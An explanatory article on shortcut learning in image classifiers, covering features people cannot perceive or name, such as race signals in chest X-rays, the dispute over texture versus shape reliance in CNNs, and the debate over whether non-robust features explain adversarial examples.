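# Shortcuts carried by features humans cannot perceive or name

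## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean that people cannot perceive or name it?

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine-learning models. A model does well on the data its developers test it on but badly elsewhere, because it depends on a pattern that held only in that data. The pattern is often obvious once somebody points it out, like the grass behind the cow in most photographs of cows, but sometimes nobody can identify it. A well-known example comes from radiology. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient identifies as Asian, Black or White. The networks did this very well, although radiologists see no sign of race in a chest X-ray. The researchers, some of them radiologists, filtered, blurred and cut up the images but could not isolate the features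 responsible.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, warned that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell. This scenario is hypothetical, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) points out that a network's ability to learn race does not imply that a diagnostic model uses it.

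Studies like these usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the chance that, given one randomly chosen Black patient and one randomly chosen patient who is not Black, the network gives the Black patient's X-ray the higher score for "Black". Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a network that always scores the Black patient higher has an AUC of 1. On chest X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues found values between 0.91 and 0.99. At 0.91, the network would put about 91 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, which is not the same as labelling 91% of patients correctly. The AUC only compares scores, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off for labelling a patient as Black or on the proportion of patients who are Black.

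### What training rewards

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. To train one, developers collect examples that each pair an input with a label, such as an X-ray with the word "pneumonia". A neural network that classifies images is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an image's pixels into a score for each label. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. An algorithm then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the examples many times. The developers then test the network on examples they held back, which usually come from the same source as the training examples.

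No one tells the network what pneumonia looks like. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point with birds. A model trained to separate landbirds from waterbirds gets labeled pictures but no explanation of what makes a bird one or the other. If most of the waterbirds are pictured on water, the model can use the water to tell the two apart.

The network works with features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. How furry an image looks is a feature. So are the brightness of one pixel in the corner and a weighted sum of ten thousand pixels that no person would think to compute.

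Ilyas and colleagues' simplest model shows why training favours anything predictive. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and rescale each feature f so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is above zero, which means that f tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "dog" if the total is positive. The loss is minus the average of y times that total. Raising the weight on f by one therefore lowers the loss by exactly the average of y × f(x), whether or not a person could see the feature or make sense of it. Real networks build their own features and use more complicated losses, but those losses also have no term for what people find sensible. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier" than any other equally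 predictive feature.

Some of the features a network uses may be hidden, meaning that they are predictive but people cannot perceive them in the input, cannot name them, or both. With hidden features, it helps to distinguish an attribute from its carrier, the pattern in the input that conveys it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospitals it came from but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that appears on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals have more of it. The attribute is the hospital, and the carrier is the token, which anyone can see. In the race study, the attribute is just as familiar, but nobody has found the carrier.

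### Shortcuts, and the trouble with defining them

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy problem that shows the mechanism in isolation. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules fit the original images: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Testing on any number of images with the same layout cannot reveal which of these rules a network has learned.

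A shortcut, then, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so, or misleads, where the model is used. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part that meet two conditions:

- In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks.
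- In deployment, once the core part is known, the spurious part carries no further information about the label.

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on the spurious part. An illustration in the same paper compares two models. The one that relies on the relevant feature misclassifies two training points but gets every test point right. The one that relies on the irrelevant feature gets every training point right but every test point wrong, so choosing between them by training accuracy would select the second model.

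Read strictly, though, this definition excludes the stars and moons example. Shape fully determines the label there, so position adds no information even in training, but the network still relied on position. The looser definition, a feature that predicts the label in training but fails in use, covers both cases but is somewhat less precise.

Researchers have not settled on a single definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three. One calls a feature a shortcut if it fails when the data change, another if its link with the label is not causal, and another if a small hostile change to the input can overturn it. A feature can meet one of these definitions and not another. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the tides and the brightness of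 the night. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious. But it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. That model takes a shortcut by the causal definition but not by the first one.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Only 4% of the papers used a causal definition. In 44%, "spurious" meant that the correlation does not generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it (a paper could count under several headings). Under that last definition, every feature that people cannot perceive is a shortcut, however well it works.

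Some features that people cannot perceive are real signal rather than shortcuts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* cites networks that have predicted how much pain patients feel from knee X-rays, and blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina. Doctors had not known about these associations. A method that removed every feature doctors cannot see would remove these signals along with the hidden shortcuts. It would also leave many visible shortcuts in place, such as the grass a model might use to recognize a cow.

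### Counterfactual inputs

If images and labels do not determine which feature the network should use, someone has to supply the missing information. One way is to create a counterfactual input by changing an existing input in one respect and giving it the label it should have after the change.

A label-changing edit alters a feature that matters and holds everything else fixed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative review became positive or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into one of the wildest, and 3 stars out of 10 into 8, but left it a review of a sports movie. When the training set includes both versions, the genre appears equally often in positive and negative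 reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. One network trained only on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, not much better than chance. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewritten ones correctly.

A label-preserving edit changes a feature that should not matter but leaves the label the same. For example, a photo of a landbird keeps the label "landbird" when its background is changed to a lake.

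Either way, the data does not include the label for the changed example. Someone who understands the task, such as a radiologist for X-rays, has to supply it or at least check it. Even simple edits are worth checking. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, depends on edits that remove a suspected feature from a text without changing its label. A graduate-level reviewer audited 100 edits that had already passed an automatic check and found that the original label still held in 94. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a human teacher compares an original image with an altered one and decides whether to add the altered one to the training set. The experiments also included a teacher that decides at random, to check that any gain comes from the judgement and not just from the extra images.

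All of this assumes that the person can tell what changed.

### Anticipating, perceiving, naming

People can fall short of that in several ways, which are easy to run together.

People may fail to anticipate a feature, so it never occurs to them to check for it. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using slight differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Similarly, textures such as fur and skin are plainly visible in photographs and everyone has words for them, but researchers did not expect image recognition networks to depend on them so much. People recognise objects by shape, and researchers assumed that networks did too.

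Researchers did not anticipate the race result either. Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021), a policy brief by one of the study's authors, explains that they had never seriously investigated whether AI could detect race from medical images because they did not think it was possible. But in this case, being told about the feature does not help much, because people also fail to perceive it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge race from 480 chest X-rays. They did marginally better than guessing. On the same images, a simple classifier that used the internal features of a diagnostic network reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists had not practised the task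 beforehand, so the result does not show whether they could learn to do it.

The remaining limit is that some features have no name. A name lets one person ask another for a change, such as putting the bird on water or making the review positive. Race has a name, so a radiologist would understand a request for the same X-ray as it would look if the patient were of another race. But the radiologist could not draw that X-ray or tell whether someone else had drawn it correctly, because the name refers to the patient's race, and the pattern that reveals it in the image is invisible. Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a very small change to the input can reverse. They are generally invisible to people and unnamed, so people cannot even ask for a change to them. The claim that experts can never specify counterfactual inputs along dimensions they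 have no concept for is about features like these, though the race case suggests that having a concept may not be enough either.

| Feature | Did people anticipate it? | Can people perceive it in the input? | Does it have a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind cows | Yes, background bias is an old problem | Yes | Yes |
| Texture of objects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Race in a chest X-ray | No | No | The attribute does, its carrier does not |
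| Non-robust features | No | No | No |

The entries for race are the least certain. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that compares two sets of radiology images and describes in words how they differ. When the researchers used it to compare racial groups, the system described differences in how the images were taken, not in anatomy. If that is correct, a radiographer could name at least part of the carrier. But on a benchmark where radiologists had confirmed the right answer, the system's top-ranked description was correct only 47% of the time. Gichoya and colleagues also found that race prediction held up in models trained on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment, which is hard to explain by image-taking alone.

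## Do image classifiers rely on texture rather than shape?

Texture is easy to see and name, but researchers disagree about how much image classifiers depend on it. When an object's texture and shape suggest different labels, standard networks of the 2010s usually classify it by texture, while people almost always classify it by shape. It is less clear which cue the networks need more in ordinary photographs, where both suggest the same label.

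### The cue-conflict experiment

The dispute is mostly about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns and combine them layer by layer. Developers usually train them on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers commonly assumed that CNNs combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into the shapes of whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested whether the networks instead mostly recognise surface textures, such as fur.

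One way to test whether classifiers rely on texture is to remove it from the images. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but ImageNet contains few images like these, so the networks may have done worse only because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers wanted more natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 images of textures from the same categories. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side. All four networks in the study classified every image correctly. They then used style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shape and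 texture cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what they had seen. The experimenters told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped their answers to the same 16 categories. The result is a number called shape bias:

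shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of answers that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, which many later studies also use, gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and none of its top three guesses was a cat.

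Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data were responsible. An earlier network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had put the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes. The researchers therefore built Stylized-ImageNet by automatically giving every photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting while keeping its label. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on the stylised images, its top five guesses included the right category for only 10% of them.

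A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the standard network under most kinds of distortion, including noise and changes in contrast but not blur, although it had never trained on these distortions. On ordinary photographs, its top prediction was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets of images and then again on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that standard networks may be taking a "shortcut" by focusing on local textures, because they need to learn little else to classify ImageNet images.

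### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of training that produces the preference for texture. They first checked whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. In one test, they used large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

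The biggest influence was data augmentation, which means randomly altering training images to give the network more variety. Developers commonly crop each image at random, sometimes keeping as little as 8% of it, and enlarge the result. Such a crop can easily lose a dog's outline but keep plenty of its fur. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Separately, Hermann and colleagues kept the random crops but made them larger, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. Together these changes brought shape bias to 62.2% without any stylised images, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

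The training objective, the task a network learns to perform, mattered less. SimCLR trains a network without labels by having it match differently altered versions of the same photograph. It gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But ordinary training with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the gain. Architecture also had little effect. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention, a different way of combining information from neighbouring parts of the image, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had 20.3%.

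Later work also suggests that training data affects whether networks rely on texture or shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks whose training imitates how human sight develops in sharpness, sensitivity to contrast and sensitivity to colour. Imitating contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias as much as imitating all three together.

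Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks retain a good deal of information about shape, even though they rely on it little when choosing an answer. They trained a simple classifier to identify an object's shape from the networks' internal activity. It was right 66% of the time for ResNet-50 and 78% for AlexNet, compared with about 6% for guessing.

### Removing one cue at a time

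Shape bias measures how often a network follows shape rather than texture when the two conflict. A network might follow texture in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, yet classify normal photographs perfectly well without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the older experiment confuses preferring a cue with needing it. They also criticise three aspects of its design. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so a boat with the "texture" of a chair contains recognisable bits of chair. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. And the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

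Their own experiment damaged one cue at a time and left the others as intact as possible. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into square tiles and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts (local shape). To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. To remove colour, they turned the photographs grey. Twenty people classified the images by choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy each kept.

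| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

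The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy when local shape was removed, but they kept 76%. With modern training, ResNet-50 kept 62% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%. EfficientNet did no better than the standard ResNet-50, so a more recent design does not always help. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, matched people most closely.

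Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. This contradicts the 2018 paper less than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues compared local texture with global shape, and on that comparison the standard ResNet-50 still lost slightly more accuracy when texture was smoothed (20%) than when the outline was broken (17%). The new experiment adds an intermediate kind of feature, the small pieces of contour that style transfer copies along with the texture. In a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, a tile of the finer grid is about 37 pixels wide.

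However, Burgert and colleagues' own measurements show that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This is a problem for the comparison, since a network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle removes more shape than the filter removes texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate a ratio J, the spread between the averages of the categories divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by an alteration is then

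damage = 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(original images)

The researchers blurred the photographs to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They compared the results where blurring and warping did about equal damage, measured by how much harder the categories became to separate. All five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

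But blur removes some shape information along with texture. At a typical setting, it lowered two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values, so the loss of shape may explain some of the networks' drop in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not isolate the two cues perfectly, and that the result depends on the alterations and features they chose. Their result does show that the ranking of texture and shape can flip when the method changes.

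### How reliable is shape bias?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the cue-conflict images and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people cannot tell what a texture is supposed to be, it is hard to interpret a network's failure to classify the image by that texture.

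The formula also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network whose answers match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one whose answers match them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When all 1,000 ImageNet categories were allowed, CNNs' answers matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With a restricted set of answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, these averages give a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

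Kim and colleagues built a replacement image set with cleaner cues. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right category first among all categories, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. Averaging the scores separately for shape and texture gives the network's sensitivity to each cue, and texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. For the standard ResNet-50, texture preference was 0.77 on the old images but 0.49 on the new ones, which is practically no preference. Since the researchers picked categories that one cue identifies well, the result may not apply to categories such as cats and cars. Still, the difference between the two image sets makes it hard to treat 22% as a fixed property of ResNet-50.

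### Newer models

Several kinds of newer model rely more on shape. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, relied more on shape than texture. So did DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so a model can develop this bias without language. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that models trained to generate images also rely much more on shape than traditional CNNs do, although the results varied a lot between objects.

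Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, added language to the training of ordinary image classifiers in two ways. One method trains the network to treat two categories as similar if their written descriptions are similar. The other passes the image features through a frozen part of a language model before they reach the classifier. Both methods shifted the networks' classifications of cue-conflict images from texture towards shape. They did much less to stop networks from using the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The ordinary network correctly classified 13% of waterbirds pictured on land, and the better method raised this only to 20%.

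Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have a shape bias between those of the old CNNs and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape biases from 53% to 74% when they asked such models to choose a category. Written instructions to attend to one cue or the other could shift shape bias only within a range of 49% to 72%. Instructions also have a limited effect on people. When Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group to ignore shape and name the texture, the group's shape bias was still about 70%.

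Those models are now several generations old. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (November 2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested recent models with downloadable weights, from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, on seven other conflicts between visual cues. The conflict closest to texture versus shape combines the coarse, blurry content of one image with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse content 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61% of the time. Some models preferred the fine detail. Current models still weigh visual cues differently from people, but they differ from one another too, so a single "texture bias" no longer describes them well.

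### Could experts have corrected it?

Reliance on texture was easy to act on once somebody had checked for it, because a person can ask for the same cat with a different surface and see whether the result is still a cat. Stylized-ImageNet applied this kind of change to a whole data set without anyone writing the edits by hand.

Experts would still have had to decide whether texture should matter, which depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five data sets each of ordinary, medical and satellite images and suppressed the same cues. The networks for ordinary photographs depended most on local shape. The satellite networks depended more on texture than the others, probably because fields and residential areas have a typical surface but no typical outline. The medical networks depended more on colour, which makes sense for photographs of skin or stained tissue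 but not for chest X-rays, since they are grey. Swapping textures while keeping the labels might improve a classifier of cats and cars, but it would train a classifier of satellite images to ignore much of the information it needs.

"Texture" may be the wrong name for what the networks use. If Burgert and colleagues are right, a standard ResNet-50 depends mostly on small pieces of contour. An expert who has read only the 2018 paper might try to remove the shortcut by replacing the cat's fur and preserving every edge, and the network could go on using the same contours. Stylised training changes colours, surfaces and small contours all at once, so it could reduce reliance on those contours even if researchers mistook them for texture. Its success would not show which change helped. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stylised training may make networks more robust whether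 or not it increases shape bias.

Experts also can't rely on a model to name the feature correctly. In one 2026 experiment, Gavrikov and colleagues showed vision-language models five solved examples in which the answer always followed the same cue, and asked them to explain the pattern. When the cue was coarse or fine detail, the models named it in at most 5% of cases and usually gave a plausible but wrong rule, such as choosing "the most prominent object".

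## What are non-robust features, and do they explain adversarial examples?

Image classifiers seem to use patterns that people can't see at all, as well as textures and small pieces of contour, which people can see once somebody points them out. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The model classified 95% of new photographs correctly, but its accuracy dropped to zero when the researchers altered those photographs by an amount too small to notice.

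Training a network changes its weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attack makes an adversarial example in much the same way, but it changes an image's pixels instead of the weights, in whichever direction raises the score of a wrong label. It takes many small steps and keeps the image within a set distance of the original.

Researchers commonly limit the changes to an image in one of two ways. The first caps the change to each colour value, for example at 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, written 8/255. The second caps the overall distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. The attack on the ResNet-50 had a distance limit of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than 1% of its range.

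Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples exploit features that actually predict the label. Earlier work mostly treated these examples as bugs, such as quirks a network learns from too little data.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions use the same set-up as the earlier example of dogs and cats, where the label y is +1 or −1, but also rescale every feature f to have a variance of 1. A feature is useful if

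E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. The larger ρ can be, the better the feature predicts the label.

A feature is robustly useful if

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is a change to the image within the limit, and "min" means using the change that does the most damage to the feature, chosen separately for each image. If the average is still positive, the feature still tends to point to the right label under attack. How furry a dog looks is probably a robust feature, since changes too small to see don't affect it.

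A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average in the second is below zero. This means that, on average, the attacker can not only erase the feature but reverse it, so that it points to the wrong label.

Which features count as non-robust depends on how much an attacker is allowed to change an image. With a large enough limit, an attacker could repaint a dog as a cat, and even furriness would be non-robust. Researchers choose limits small enough that people are unlikely to notice the changes, so the category depends partly on human eyesight. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training uses the worst allowed change to each image but keeps the original label, so relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

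### Ten thousand weak pixels

A simple example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how a feature can be both very useful and very fragile. Suppose that each image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel equals 0.02 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless, because guessing the label from its sign works only 50.8% of the time.

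A classifier can add up all 10,000 pixels and predict the label from the sign of the total. The label contributes 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 to the total, in the direction of the correct answer. The noise largely cancels out, so its standard deviation in the total is only √10,000 = 100. The classifier is therefore wrong only when the noise is more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which makes it right 97.7% of the time.

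An attacker then moves every pixel by 0.04 against the label. Each pixel now equals −0.02 times the label plus noise, so the total centres on −200 times the label, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. In terms of the definitions, the attack lowers the usefulness of the rescaled total from 0.89 to −0.89.

To a person, images from both categories look like static, before and after the attack. The change to each pixel is only a twenty-fifth of the standard deviation of the noise, and no single pixel shows anything a person could see or describe. The sum of the pixels can be described, as the brightness of the image. But if the label instead raised an arbitrary half of the pixels and lowered the rest, a classifier that added the first half and subtracted the second would be exactly as accurate and as fragile, and no ordinary word would describe what it measured.

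Tsipras and colleagues also include a visible feature that the attacker cannot reverse. If this feature, which equals +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. The best combination of this feature and the 10,000 pixels is right 99.2% of the time without the attack, but only about 10% of the time under it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in their setting. When the visible feature is 95% reliable, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on normal data is at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because a classifier that accurate has to use the fragile pixels.

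Real photographs may work in a similar way. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at weighted sums of pixels for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The sums that measured fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single sum was clearly useful but non-robust. Goh obtained a useful, non-robust feature by combining many of the weak sums.

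### Training on images that look mislabelled

None of this shows that neural networks actually learn such features from photographs. To test that, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features predicted the label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target category. In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next category on the list, so every cat had the target "deer" and every dog had the target "frog".
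3. They altered the image within the distance limit of 0.5 until the network classified it as the target.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with clear pictures of cats labeled "deer". Yet the new network classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, the figures were 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with fixed targets and 96.6% with ordinary training. If the invisible changes were only bugs in the first network, the new network could not have learned anything from them that helped it classify normal photographs.

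The lower result, for fixed targets, is the stronger evidence. The visible content of an image is unrelated to its new label when targets are random, but misleading when they are fixed, because every image of a cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned only from visible content would call cats deer in the test and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network had to learn a good deal from the invisible changes, even though the visible content also predicted the training labels.

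The online journal Distill published several comments on the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh (2019) raised the concern that the attack might also shift robust features very slightly towards the target. With random targets, these features are otherwise unrelated to the new labels, so a network could learn from even a faint shift. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a simple classifier on only ten features, taken from a simple robust classifier. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Leakage could therefore explain a substantial part of the result for random targets, and more complex robust features might leak more. With fixed targets, Goh's classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so he found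 no leakage there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they built the version with fixed targets partly for this reason.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues agree in a sense. They describe a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A second network trained on such mistakes will also learn to associate green with frogs, which will help it recognise real ones. But copying helps on new photographs only if the copied features predict the correct labels, and the experiment was meant to show that they do.

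Other researchers have repeated the experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of medical images. On chest X-rays, the network trained on seemingly mislabelled images distinguished pneumonia from normal lungs with 81.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On tissue slides in nine categories, it reached 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%. This study did not repeat the version with fixed targets, so some of the accuracy could come from leakage.

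### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain useful features, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made some without useful features. He trained one network as the target and ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. His attack pushed the target towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the right one. He reasoned that the ten would react to any feature that predicts the label, so the attack would have to exploit something peculiar to the target.

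These examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran then tried them on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them, and they fooled it only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. He also repeated the experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on his examples gave the correct label for 2.5% of ordinary test photographs and the next label on the list, such as "deer" for a cat, for 75.9%, so it had learned the visible mislabelling, as a person would have.

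Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when nothing in the data requires it. In his toy problem, the images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two kinds of image even if an attacker changes every pixel a lot. But after Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fit nearly all the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust when training stopped early.

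Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They write that they meant only that fixing the bugs would not get rid of all adversarial examples, and never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs.

Nakkiran's objection is harder to answer. He calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous because every data set has features that satisfy it. For example, one could define a feature that equals furriness on every natural image but reverses when anyone alters the image slightly. This feature is useful and non-robust, but it exists only because someone defined it that way. Goh found a related problem. Mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, very fragile one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part predicts anything.

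Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definitions allow Goh's mixtures, but point out that the experiment with fixed targets rules them out. If networks relied on such mixtures, the attack would have reversed only the useless part. The new network would then have connected the useful part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photographs. So the case for non-robust features rests more on the experiment than on the definitions.

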